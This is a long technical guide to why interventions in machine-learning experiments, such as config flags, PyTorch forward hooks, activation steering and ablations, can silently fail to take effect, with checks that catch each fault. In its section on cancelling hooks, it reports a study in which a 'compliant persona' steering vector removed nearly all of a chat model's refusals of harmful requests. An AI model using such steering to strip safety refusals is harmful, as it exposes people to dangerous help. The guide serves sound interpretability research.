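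Xia and colleagues recommend simplifying models by removing components that have little effect, so anyone acting on such a zero would have deleted a component that nobody had tested. The agent also chooses its next experiments by the size of past effects, so the zero would have led it away from that component. Recording a failure instead lowers the success rate by a few points, but it leaves the question open, and somebody who knows the code can make the edit by hand. However, the table then omits the components that are hardest to locate in code, and these may differ from the rest.

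Two details of the BioLORD results are still reasons to check the edited code. The paper states that ablating the decomposed latent space tended to worsen predictions, but its results table has no row for that component, and the failure analysis describes only attempts that left the code unchanged. The table also gives the same error (0.2060) and correlation (0.7288) for two different ablations, one of a training penalty and one of the step that combines the model's internal vectors. The match could be chance, but it would also occur if both runs had trained the same code.

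Even a modified file is only weak evidence of delivery, since the agent may have edited a function that the training script never calls.

### Checks for lost settings

The simplest precaution is to make the program reject any key it doesn't know. In the worked-examples case, this means using `parse_args` and replacing `config.get("n_examples", 0)` with `config["n_examples"]`, which raises an error if the key is missing. That line must also sit outside the block that catches exceptions. Giving the intervention's setting no default also helps, because the experimenter then has to set its value for every arm, including the baseline. An experimenter can test the safeguard the way Wu tested his, by breaking something on purpose, such as misspelling a flag and checking that the run stops at once.

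Strict parsing doesn't catch a valid setting that no code uses. To catch one, the program should log the resolved value where it is used. Printing the configuration at the start of the run is not enough. In the example, the log should come from inside `build_prompt`, after the exception handler, and give the number of examples in the prompt, because the configuration might specify eight while the list is empty. A count over the whole run, such as "8 examples in 160 of 200 prompts", also reveals partial delivery.

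Some switches are supposed to change several things at once, and one logged value cannot confirm all the changes. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) documents such a switch well, in an experiment that removes the agents' access to the history of earlier trials. The paper traces the switch from a command-line flag to an environment variable and then to the three channels it closes: the history in the prompt, the tools for reading old versions, and shell commands that touch the history files. It also notes that the agents can still read the current best code, because they have to edit it. With this description, a reader can check each channel separately.

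The strongest of these checks compares the requests sent in each arm. The program hashes every request just before sending it, and the experimenter compares the two arms' hashes item by item. If the intervention adds text to every prompt, all the pairs should differ. If 40 of 200 pairs match, the intervention reached at most 80% of the items, so the fraction *f* in the dilution formula is at most 0.8. Two baseline runs should match on every item.

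Different hashes are less informative than matching ones. A timestamp or the name of the arm in the request makes every pair of hashes differ, so the program should hash only the text that the model reads, and the experimenter should print and compare at least one pair of inputs. Hashing the input cannot confirm an intervention that acts inside the model. When a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream or loads a LoRA adapter, both arms should receive the same text, and matching hashes show only that the prompts were the same.

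## Hooks that never fire or change nothing

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. The top module is the whole model. It contains the layers, and each layer contains smaller modules such as attention and linear maps (multiplications by a matrix of weights). A hook attaches to one of these modules and has an effect only if the program runs that module and uses what the hook returns.

### How a forward hook works

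Each module keeps its computation in a method called `forward`. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a guide for users, and PyTorch's *Module*, the reference page, describe how a forward hook works:

1. The experimenter registers a function on a module with `register_forward_hook`. PyTorch attaches it to that module and returns a handle for removing it later.
2. The program calls the module like a function, as in `module(x)`. This call runs `forward` and any hooks.
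3. Once `forward` has computed an output, PyTorch calls the hook with the module, a tuple of its positional inputs, and the output.
4. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output in the rest of the computation. If it returns `None`, the original output stands.

In Python, a function without a `return` statement returns `None`. PyTorch therefore can't distinguish a hook that only reads the output from one that was meant to change it but is missing its `return`. An older version, quoted in the forum thread *Modify output forward hooks*, stopped with an error if a forward hook returned anything.

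A hook can also overwrite the output tensor in place, without a `return`. Overwriting the inputs there doesn't affect what `forward` computed, because `forward` has already finished. PyTorch's pre-hooks run just before `forward`, so they can change its inputs.

### A steering hook with two faults

The script below should steer a chatbot by adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 12. Each layer of this model returns a tuple whose first element is the stream.

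```python
vector = torch.load("less_flattery.pt").to(model.device, model.dtype)
strength = 8.0

def steer(module, args, output):
    hidden = output[0]
    hidden = hidden + strength * vector

for name, module in model.named_modules():
    if name == "layers.12":
        module.register_forward_hook(steer)

answers = generate(model, prompts)
```

It runs without an error and produces the baseline's answers. `named_modules` gives full paths, so the layer's name is `model.layers.12`, the filter matches nothing, and the loop registers no hook. The hook would not work even with the right name, because it computes the sum and then returns nothing. The correction takes two lines:

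```python
    return (hidden + strength * vector,) + output[1:]  # in steer, as its last line
    if name == "model.layers.12":                      # in the loop
```

Either fault alone makes the treated arm a no-op. An experimenter who corrects the wrong name but misses the other fault will get the same scores again, and may take them as evidence that the vector does nothing, even though it still hasn't taken effect.

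Three checks catch both faults. They count the modules that matched, count how often the hook fired, and compare the stream before and after:

```python
fired, seen = 0, []

def steer(module, args, output):
    global fired
    fired += 1
    return (output[0] + strength * vector,) + output[1:]

def watch(module, args):             # reads the input of layer 13
    seen.append(args[0].clone())

targets = [m for n, m in model.named_modules() if n == "model.layers.12"]
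assert len(targets) == 1             # modules matched

model.get_submodule("model.layers.13").register_forward_pre_hook(watch)
model(**prompt)                      # without steering
targets[0].register_forward_hook(steer)
model(**prompt)                      # with steering

assert fired == 1                    # firings
assert not torch.equal(seen[0], seen[1])
assert torch.equal(seen[1], seen[0] + strength * vector)
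```

The comparison uses the input to layer 13. A comparison inside `steer` would pass even without the `return`, because the sum differs from the original even if it never reaches the rest of the model. The last two lines are both necessary, since a strength of zero would satisfy the final one. If rounding differs between the two runs, the final line can allow a small tolerance.

If the model passes the stream to its layers as a keyword argument, `args` will be empty and `watch` will stop with an error. By default, PyTorch gives hooks only the positional arguments. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` gives it the keyword arguments too.

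### Hooks on the wrong object

Module names change when a tool wraps the model. `torch.compile` puts `_orig_mod.` in front of every name, and PyTorch's older tool for running a model on several GPUs adds `module.`. A filter that worked on the unwrapped model then matches nothing.

Looser filters can match too many modules. In a 32-layer model, the test `"layers.1" in name` matches layer 1, layers 10 to 19 and every smaller module inside them. The script should therefore check that the filter matches exactly the intended number of modules, not just at least one. For a single layer, PyTorch's `get_submodule` is simpler and raises an error if the name doesn't exist.

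A hook can also be attached to a module with the right name in the wrong copy of the model. This happens easily when a script loads the model once to compute the steering vector and again to generate answers. Converting a model can also create a copy. The forum thread *Register_forward_hook is not supported on ScriptModules* shows this for an older version of TorchScript, a PyTorch tool that translates models into a form that can run without Python. The original module printed the hook's message when called, but the translated version had lost the hook.

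Copying a model can also contaminate the baseline. A deep copy in Python includes any hooks the model already has, and removing a hook from the original doesn't remove it from the copy. If the script runs its baseline on the copy, both arms get the intervention.

Some tools replace modules inside a loaded model, for example by swapping linear layers for compressed versions that use less memory. Any hooks on the old modules are lost. It is safest to register hooks last, on the same object that will generate the answers.

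### Modules that never run

Calling `layer.forward(x)` instead of `layer(x)` bypasses the layer's hooks. Both give the same output when there are no hooks, so the mistake can go unnoticed in a hand-written generation loop until somebody adds one. According to PyTorch's reference page, a direct call "silently ignores" hooks. A reply in the forum thread *Any different between model(input) and model.forward(input)* explains that the module's `__call__` method runs the hooks, and a direct call to `forward` skips that method.

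Sometimes a hook never fires because the library never calls the module it is attached to. In *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a user put the same hook on two modules and got one message instead of two. The hook that didn't fire was on `out_proj`, the last linear map in PyTorch's standard attention module. The attention module passes the weights of `out_proj` directly to a function and never calls `out_proj`. This is by design, so an experimenter who wants to change that output has to hook the whole attention module.

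A hook inside PyTorch's ready-made transformer layer, `TransformerEncoderLayer`, could fire throughout training and then stop at evaluation, when the experimenter measures the outcome. The layer has a fast path, a single optimised function that does the work of all its smaller modules without calling them, so hooks on those modules don't fire. According to PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer*, the layer takes this path only under certain conditions, including that the model is in evaluation mode and isn't computing gradients. In *`register_forward_hook` doesn't work for NestedTensor*, a user ruled out checkpoint loading as the cause before tracing the missing hook calls to the fast path.

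The current PyTorch source code fixes this by skipping the fast path if the layer or any module inside it has a forward hook or pre-hook. The documented list of conditions doesn't mention the change. As a side effect, even a hook that changes nothing now moves the layer onto different code, which may round differently. Putting the same hook in the baseline arm, with its strength set to zero, keeps both arms on the same path. Most chat models have their own layer code, so this case mainly concerns smaller models that researchers build from PyTorch's standard parts.

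The fast path also affected attention masks, which control which positions a model may use. An experimenter can use a mask as an intervention, for example to hide one sentence of the input from the rest. In *TransformerEncoder mask not working with eval() and no_grad()*, users report that the mask had no effect in evaluation mode. One user found the problem fixed in version 1.12.1, but another saw it again in 2.0.0. A third reported a fix in 2.0.1, but a fourth still had the problem in that version. The mask worked in training mode, but that mode also turns on dropout, which adds noise to every answer.

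One of the fixes, PyTorch's *disable src mask for transformer and multiheadattention fastpath (#81277)*, turned off the fast path whenever a program passed such a mask. The current documentation allows one mask on the fast path again, so an old report of a fix can't replace a test on the installed version.

A related risk remains by design. A program can tell these layers that its mask is causal, meaning that each position may use only earlier ones. According to PyTorch's documentation, if that hint is wrong, the layer may apply either the supplied mask or a causal one, depending on factors such as the hardware.

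Some libraries have hook points that work only when a separate option is on. TransformerLens, a library for studying the inside of language models, has one for the output of each attention head. It computes these outputs only if the user turns on `use_attn_result`, because they take a lot of memory. With the option off, nothing passes through the hook point. The library's usual functions for adding hooks won't add one there, but a function attached directly to the hook point bypasses this check and never runs.

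An experimenter can find out which modules run by registering a global hook, which fires after every module call in the program, and printing each module's name. An intervention on a module missing from the list can't take effect. In PyTorch, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* registers such a hook. The documentation recommends it only for debugging and profiling, but it is well suited to this check.

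### Compiled models and recorded graphs

`torch.compile` speeds up a model by translating its Python code into a faster program. It originally left hooks out of that program. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023, last updated January 2026), hooks now work if the user registers them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards. By default, the compiled program does not check whether hooks have been added or removed since.

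The commit that set this default, *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default (#98371)*, acknowledges that it leaves "silent correctness issues". It added a warning for hooks that exist before compilation, which do work. Hooks added later may never run, and the commit message says that warning about them wasn't possible at the time.

This can make the arms identical, with both unsteered or both steered. If the script compiles the model, runs the baseline and then adds the steering hook, it may run the baseline twice. If it compiles with the hook in place, runs the treated arm and then removes the hook, the baseline may still be steered. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` makes PyTorch check for hook changes and recompile, but slows it somewhat. Compiling a fresh copy of the model for each arm also works. If the compiler can't translate a hook, the hook's author can mark it with `torch._dynamo.disable`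 so that it runs as ordinary Python. A reply in *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins* calls this approach reasonable.

Recorded GPU graphs, called CUDA graphs on Nvidia hardware, can also keep hooks from firing. Generating one token takes many small GPU operations, and starting each one from Python adds time. A program can instead record the whole sequence once and replay it for every later token. Python doesn't run during a replay, so a hook registered after the recording never fires.

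If a hook is present when the graph is recorded, its GPU operations become part of the graph, so the edit happens at every replay, but its firing counter only counts the recordings. Ordinary Python values also stay fixed at their values from the recording. If the script records the graph with a strength of 0 and then tries 2, 4 and 8, all four runs give the baseline. To make the strength adjustable, the script has to keep it in a GPU tensor and overwrite that tensor's contents between runs.

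An `if` statement in the hook has the same problem, because the recording contains only the branch that ran. A hook meant to steer only on harmful requests would steer on every request or on none, depending on whether the recorded request was harmful. Since version 2.12, which PyTorch (2026) released in May, a graph can include both branches if the hook uses `torch.cond` instead of `if`.

### Hooks on a serving engine

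Experimenters who need many answers often run the model on a serving engine, a program that handles many requests at once as fast as possible. One popular engine, vLLM, has no built-in way for users to change a model's internal activity, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *vLLM Hook v1*. They maintain a plug-in for that purpose at IBM.

The first version of the plug-in, from March 2026, took over the step in which the engine loads the model, because the experimenter's script never holds the model that produces the answers. The script sends prompts to the engine, where a component called a worker builds the model on the GPU. There are no modules to hook before loading, and afterwards the engine may compile the model or record graphs, which would not include a hook added later. If an experimenter instead loads a separate copy of the model in the script and hooks that, the hook will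 work in a quick test but won't affect the engine's answers, which come from the other copy.

Version 1 of the plug-in, which Ko and colleagues described in November 2026, adds its own code to vLLM's worker and by default builds the edit into the recorded graphs. Users can still install ordinary forward hooks, but these run only in eager mode, where the engine runs the model's Python code at every step. To move a working hook from a research script to the engine, users must therefore either turn the graphs off, which slows generation, or use the plug-in's own steering worker.

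The simplified code in the paper also shows why a flag is weaker evidence than a count. The code sets `_hooks_installed` to `True` before it searches the model for attention modules to hook, so the flag would still be `True` if none of a new model's module names matched.

IBM's project page, *vLLM.hook*, reports that when the plug-in saves the internal state at every token, the values are equivalent to those from a separate extraction method built into vLLM. This is good evidence that the plug-in reads the right tensors, but steering needs its own test because writing to the stream uses a different code path.

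### Hooks that run and change nothing

A layer that returns a tuple often includes other values besides the residual stream, such as attention weights, which the script may never use. A hook that adds its vector to one of these unused values runs but doesn't change the model's answers.

A hook that indexes into a layer's output can also break when a library changes what its layers return. Suppose a hook runs `output[0].add_(vector)`, which adds the vector in place. If the layer returns a tuple, `output[0]` is the stream for the whole batch. If a later version returns the stream itself, a tensor with one slice per prompt, `output[0]` is the first prompt's slice. The same line then steers only the first prompt in each batch and raises no error.

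Two hooks on one module can cancel each other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) describes a hook that steers a chat model by adding a "compliant persona" vector at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from 97.4% to 1.6%. Another hook removes the residual stream's component along the same direction. With both hooks on layer 20, the model refused 96.8% of harmful requests.

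Let *h* be the stream, *u* the direction as a vector of length one, and *a* the amount of steering. The steering hook turns *h* into *h* + *au*. The other hook subtracts the component along *u*, which is now (*h*·*u*) + *a*, and leaves

*h* + *au* − ((*h*·*u*) + *a*)*u* = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

The amount *a* drops out, so this arm is the same as one with removal and no steering. Zhong and Li count the 96.8% as their strongest evidence that the persona direction controls refusal, but the recovery follows largely from the algebra. Their result for removal at layer 22 is more informative, because two more layers had processed the steered stream before the removal, and refusals still returned to 85.9%.

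The outcome also depends on the order of the hooks. PyTorch runs them in the order they were registered unless the user sets `prepend=True`. If the removal hook had run first, none of the steering would have been removed.

### Reading the counts

For text generation, the experimenter can calculate how many times a hook should fire. The first pass through the model processes the prompt and produces the first new token, and each further token takes one more pass. Zhong and Li generated up to 150 tokens for each of 313 prompts, one prompt at a time, so a counter on one layer should read at most 313 × 150 = 46,950 per arm. A count of exactly 313 would suggest that the hook ran on the prompts but not on the generated tokens, as would happen on an engine that replays recorded graphs only for generated tokens.

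| Fault | Modules matched | Firings | Next layer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter matches nothing | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Hook on another copy of the model | As expected | 0 | Unchanged |
| Direct call to `forward`, or a fused function | As expected | 0 | Unchanged |
| Hook added after the program recorded a graph | As expected | 0 | Unchanged |
| Hook returns nothing, or edits an unused part of the tuple | As expected | As expected | Unchanged |
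| In-place edit of the first prompt only | As expected | As expected | Changed for one prompt per batch |
| Hook present while the program recorded a graph | As expected | Far too few | Changed as intended |

In the last case the low count is a false alarm. A Python hook that reads the stream can't show whether the edit took effect, because it doesn't run during replays either. The experimenter has to record a copy of the stream into a fixed block of GPU memory along with the edit, then inspect that memory after the replay. Ko and colleagues use such buffers to capture internal states.

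Each firing of the hook covers a whole batch, so the number of firings doesn't show how many prompts the hook changed. The comparison should therefore include every prompt in at least one full batch of the size used in the experiment. Batching can affect results even when the hook reaches every prompt. Zhong and Li got systematically different steered answers when they padded prompts to equal length and ran them together, so they ran each prompt separately.

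Keeping the count for the whole run adds little overhead, and the script can save it next to each arm's score. The script can also be set not to write a score for a treated arm whose count is zero.

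## Steering and ablation at the wrong place or time

A hook can run and change the next layer's input as intended, and the treated arm can still match the baseline. The outcome may depend on tokens or layers that the edit doesn't reach, or the model's arithmetic may cancel the edit. In other cases, the edit does take effect, but the model compensates for it and answers almost as before, so the experimenter looks for a bug that doesn't exist.

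### What an edit can reach

Let *h*(*L*, *t*) be the residual stream at token *t* as it enters layer *L*. Leaving out normalisation, the layer updates the stream in two steps, here adapted from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*:

*m*(*L*, *t*) = *h*(*L*, *t*) + Attn(*h*(*L*, 1), …, *h*(*L*, *t*))

*h*(*L*+1, *t*) = *m*(*L*, *t*) + MLP(*m*(*L*, *t*))

Attn is attention, the only step that reads other tokens, and MLP is the small network that follows it. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each token. To update token *t*, it compares that token's query with the keys of tokens 1 to *t*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of those tokens' values.

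An edit to *h*(*L*, *t*) changes the key and value that layer *L* computes from token *t*, and later tokens read both.

| Quantity | Can an edit to *h*(*L*, *t*) change it? |
|---|---|
| Stream at token *t*, from the output of layer *L* on | Yes |
| Stream at later tokens, from the output of layer *L* on | Yes, through the keys and values of token *t* |
| Stream at later tokens, up to the input of layer *L* | Only if the edit changes a generated token |
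| Anything at earlier tokens | No |

The model predicts each token from the residual stream at the previous token, after the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so editing its output at one token can affect only the prediction of the next token. An experimenter who edits the last layer's output at a name in the middle of a prompt therefore can't change the answer at the end. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers a model at layer 40, about halfway through the network, so that the later layers can act on the edit.

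### Edits that come too late

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and asks for the letter A or B. The model predicts the letter at token 40, the last prompt token. A hook that steers only generated tokens makes its first edit at token 41, which is the letter the model has already chosen. With deterministic decoding, every letter will therefore match the baseline's. Any explanation after the letter may well differ, so someone skimming the outputs could think the steering works.

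Steering only the output tokens is a normal choice for long answers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists it as one of four common options, along with steering all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, or all tokens. It has no effect on a test with a one-letter answer, because the model picks the letter before the steering starts.

A related fault occurs when a script adds its hook after the model's first pass, which processes the prompt. That pass stores every layer's keys and values for the prompt in the KV cache and predicts the first token of the answer, so the hook leaves both unchanged. Each later pass adds only the keys and values of one new token.

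The script may contain no obvious mistake. To save time, an experimenter might process a long shared prompt once and use the cache in both arms. Some serving engines can do this automatically. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang share cached keys and values between requests that begin with the same text. As with cached answers, if the engine looks up entries by text alone, the second arm gets the first arm's keys and values for the prompt. Clearing the cache between arms prevents this.

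An edit to the key-value cache can come too late to affect the first token of the answer. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) adds vectors to the cached key and value of the last prompt token. By the time that cache entry exists, the model has normally used the last prompt token to predict the start of the answer. The method therefore appends a neutral token, such as a newline, so that the model makes this prediction from the neutral token, after the edit.

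Steering only the output tokens and not the prompt can also make the intervention far too weak. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used strengths of up to 3 when steering all tokens, but up to 50 in Gemma and 80 in LLaMA when steering only output tokens. A strength chosen for all tokens could therefore produce a null result if applied only to the output.

The number of steered tokens is a poor measure of how much the steering takes effect. Zhu and Zhu steered four models on five tasks over a short span of tokens, starting at the last prompt token. Steering just one token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, because every later token can attend to that token's keys and values.

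Comparing the key-value caches of the edited and unedited runs shows where the edit took effect. If the hook changes the output of layer 12 at every prompt token, the cached prompt entries should match up to layer 12 and differ from layer 13 on. If they match in every layer, the prompt pass ran without the edit.

### Edits at the wrong layer

When a hook removes the residual stream's component along a direction *u*, as in Zhong and Li's experiment, later layers can write it again. If the layers before the hook write 6 units along *u* and the layers after it write 10, the hook removes the 6 but the 10 remain. Later layers may also copy the information back from tokens that the hook didn't edit.

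A measurement right after the hook would show no component along the ablated direction, so the ablation would look complete even if later layers added the direction back. The experimenter should measure the component again after the last layer, at the token that predicts the answer. To keep the direction out, the hook has to remove it after every attention and MLP step, at every token. Editing the weights has the same effect. The experimenter replaces each matrix *W* that writes to the stream with *W* − *uu*ᵀ*W*, where *u* is the direction scaled to length one, and removes *u* from the embeddings and biases in the same way.

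Layer numbers are another source of error. Transformers, a widely used library for running open-weight models, can return the stream at every depth in a list called `hidden_states`. Entry 0 is the embedding, the vector that represents each token before any layer has run, so entry 12 is the input of `layers[12]`. An experimenter who computes a steering vector from entry 12 and adds it to the output of `layers[12]` applies it one layer too late.

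Being off by one layer may not matter much for steering, since one layer usually changes the stream only a little. It matters more for patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. Replacing the output of `layers[12]` with entry 12 deletes everything that layer did. A simple test is to patch the model's own activations back into the same prompt, which should leave the output unchanged.

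A steering vector computed from entry 0, the embedding output, can be exactly zero. Steering vectors often come from the last token of each prompt, and in a chat model that token is usually the same for every prompt because the chat format supplies it. Its embedding is then the same too, unless the model adds position information at that stage, so the difference between the two sets of prompts is zero. In that case, the first result of a layer sweep that starts at entry 0 will be identical to the baseline.

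### Edits that cancel exactly

Some edits change a tensor but can't change the model's output, however large they are.

**A constant added to all logits.** A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities, and adding a constant *c* to each gives

exp(*z*ᵢ + *c*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *c*) = *e*ᶜ exp(*z*ᵢ) / (*e*ᶜ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

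A script meant to favour the answer "Yes" might contain `logits += 5` instead of `logits[:, yes_id] += 5`. The first version raises every token's logit by the same amount, so the token probabilities don't change.

The cancellation fails if a later step treats logits differently according to their size or sign. The usual repetition penalty, for example, divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones. An experimenter who reads raw logits will also see a change even though the probabilities stay the same. For this reason, Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before measuring an effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

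**The same vector added to every key.** Attention scores a query *q* against the key *k*ⱼ of token *j* as *q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the key. Adding a vector *b* to every key gives

*q*·(*k*ⱼ + *b*)/√*d* = *q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d* + *q*·*b*/√*d*

The last term is the same for every *j*, so it drops out of the softmax that turns scores into weights. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and tested it on a trained classifier of positive and negative sentences. Each of its attention layers adds one fixed vector to all its keys, another to its queries and a third to its values. Replacing the vectors added to the keys with random numbers between −5 and 5 left accuracy at 96.4%. Doing the same for the queries cut accuracy to 70.1%, and doing it for the values cut it to 49.1%. In a separate test, rounding still changed the models'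 internal states by up to about 0.0001, so a check for exact equality would have wrongly suggested that the intervention worked.

Most current language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then contains *q*·*R*(*j* − *i*)(*k*ⱼ + *b*), where *i* is the position of the query and *R* is the rotation. The term *q*·*R*(*j* − *i*)*b* varies with *j*, so it no longer cancels. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves the related result that rotation generally produces unequal attention weights even when all the keys are identical.

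When the experimenter adds *b* after the rotation, it cancels again, but only if every key gets it. Editing the prompt's cached keys doesn't change the keys of tokens the model generates later, so the edit shifts attention between the prompt and the answer. The proof also fails if the model normalises its keys after the edit.

Unlike editing keys alone, steering the residual stream also changes the queries and values. Because attention weights sum to one, adding a vector to every value adds the same vector to the attention output.

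**A multiple of the all-ones vector before LayerNorm.** LayerNorm is a step that rescales the stream before a layer reads it. It subtracts the mean μ of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If an edit adds *c* to every entry, the mean becomes μ + *c*, and each deviation stays the same:

(*x*ᵢ + *c*) − (μ + *c*) = *x*ᵢ − μ

The standard deviation depends only on these deviations, so the output of LayerNorm doesn't change either. In GPT-2, every layer and the final step that computes the logits read the stream through LayerNorm, so the constant stays in the stream to the end without affecting anything.

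A steering hook can mistakenly compute `hidden + strength` instead of `hidden + strength * vector`. This bug still changes the next layer's input, so a test should check that the input changed by the intended vector, not just that it changed.

Many newer models use RMSNorm instead. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. It divides by the root mean square of the entries, which depends on *c*, so the same faulty hook has an effect in Llama but not in GPT-2. Both kinds of normalisation cancel a change of scale, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the whole stream after the last layer therefore has almost no effect. Doubling it earlier changes the output because the later layers' contributions are then smaller relative to the rest of the stream.

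### Small effects that are real

Removing a part of a model that seems important often changes the answer surprisingly little, because later parts compensate. Researchers first saw this effect, called self-repair, in GPT-2 Small's attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer. When they removed the heads that copy a name into the answer, later "backup" heads copied it instead.

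McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Averaged over these replacements, the ablated layer's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit fell to about zero, so the ablation had taken effect. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the logit, and later MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. For middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

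An attention head's direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in that logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect.

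Part of it is a by-product of normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, with no later part to respond, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

where *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 10 and a head that contributed 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but call the figure a rough indication.

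In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) got a much lower figure, at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. They studied single neurons and similar small units in four chat models that judged statements true or false. They also argue that the compensating parts oppose the signal all the time rather than switching on after damage, so weakening the signal weakens the opposition too.

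To test this, they varied the signal in small steps. At a dose λ of 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite answer. A later part's contribution followed the line *own* + γλ, where *own* is its contribution at λ = 0 and the slope γ is negative for parts that oppose the signal. Of 81 candidate parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

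Replacing an activation with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt changes it by different amounts, and the experimenter usually doesn't know how large any of these changes is. A small effect may therefore result from a small change to the activation or from other parts of the model compensating for it.

Measuring the model just after the edit and again further on separates these explanations from non-delivery:

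| Explanation | Just after the edit | Later layers' contributions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit never arrived | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The edit cancels, or can't reach the answer | Changed | Unchanged at the answer | Unchanged |
| The part matters little here, or the dose is small | Changed | Little change | Little change |
| Later layers compensate | Changed | Clear change against the edit | Little change |

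These measurements should cover many prompts, because McGrath and colleagues found large differences between individual swaps. To confirm compensation, an experimenter can hold the later layers at their baseline outputs and repeat the ablation. If the full loss appears, the later layers were compensating for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) develops another approach, which is to ablate the main parts first and then look for parts that have become important as a result.

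Models can also recover from steering while writing a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic throughout their responses. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, remarked that something was wrong and returned to the question. Switching off 26 internal features linked to staying on topic made repeated attempts 25% less frequent, which suggests that these features contribute to the recovery. The rate of explicit recovery was only 3.8%, too low to explain a null result across a whole test set.

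### When steering really fails

Many steering vectors don't work even when they reach the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vector can replace worked examples in the prompt, using up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the experimenter adds it to the stream. A task vector is the stream copied from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream in a prompt without them.

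The experiments covered every layer and, for function vectors, also strengths from 0.5 to 64 and head counts from 2 to 1,024. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the best setting reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five worked examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default strength and few heads | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
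| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Many apparent failures became successes when more settings were tried, so a null result at one strength is weak evidence against a method. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best result from many settings, which favours steering, but in 24% of pairs no setting recovered even half the accuracy. Success on some models shows that the method works in general, but the edit may not have been applied in the others, because model code differs. Da Silva and colleagues left two model families out of the task-vector test because library versions had changed how they handle caching and tokens.

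Steering strength can be too high as well as too low. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the intended trait typically grew stronger and then faded, while the text kept becoming less coherent. An experimenter who tries only a very high strength may therefore record a null result for a vector that works at a lower one.

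Steering also worked better for some behaviours than for others. It scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, against 87.9 for describing the trait in the prompt. For imitating public figures it scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. The good result for personality traits shows that the edits reached the model, so a general failure to apply them is unlikely to explain the poor result for public figures. Bas and Novak used a single layer, and another might have worked better for public figures.

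A result from Belitsky and colleagues is harder to interpret. They tried to make models reason step by step, and used ordinary steering as a comparison for their cache method. They steered only generated tokens, at one of three middle layers, with strengths of 0.5, 1 or 3. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.6 to +1.5 points. The accuracies alone don't show whether the vector was useless or applied too weakly. The cache method did somewhat better, with changes of −0.5 to +2.8 points.

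A steering vector can also have the wrong sign and move the model away from the intended behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard vector did this at most layers on three of four tasks. Averaging over layers or prompts with opposite effects could give a result near zero. Testing negative strengths as well, and looking at each layer separately, would reveal these effects.

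Some steering vectors work poorly because the differences they are averaged from point in different directions. The standard method averages the difference in activations between pairs of examples with and without the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions, while their size matters little. Bas and Novak likewise found no relation between the size of the difference and steering success (a correlation of −0.05). However, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of how well the two sets of activations separate predict success. Checking whether the differences point in similar directions takes little time and can explain a null result that looks like a bug.

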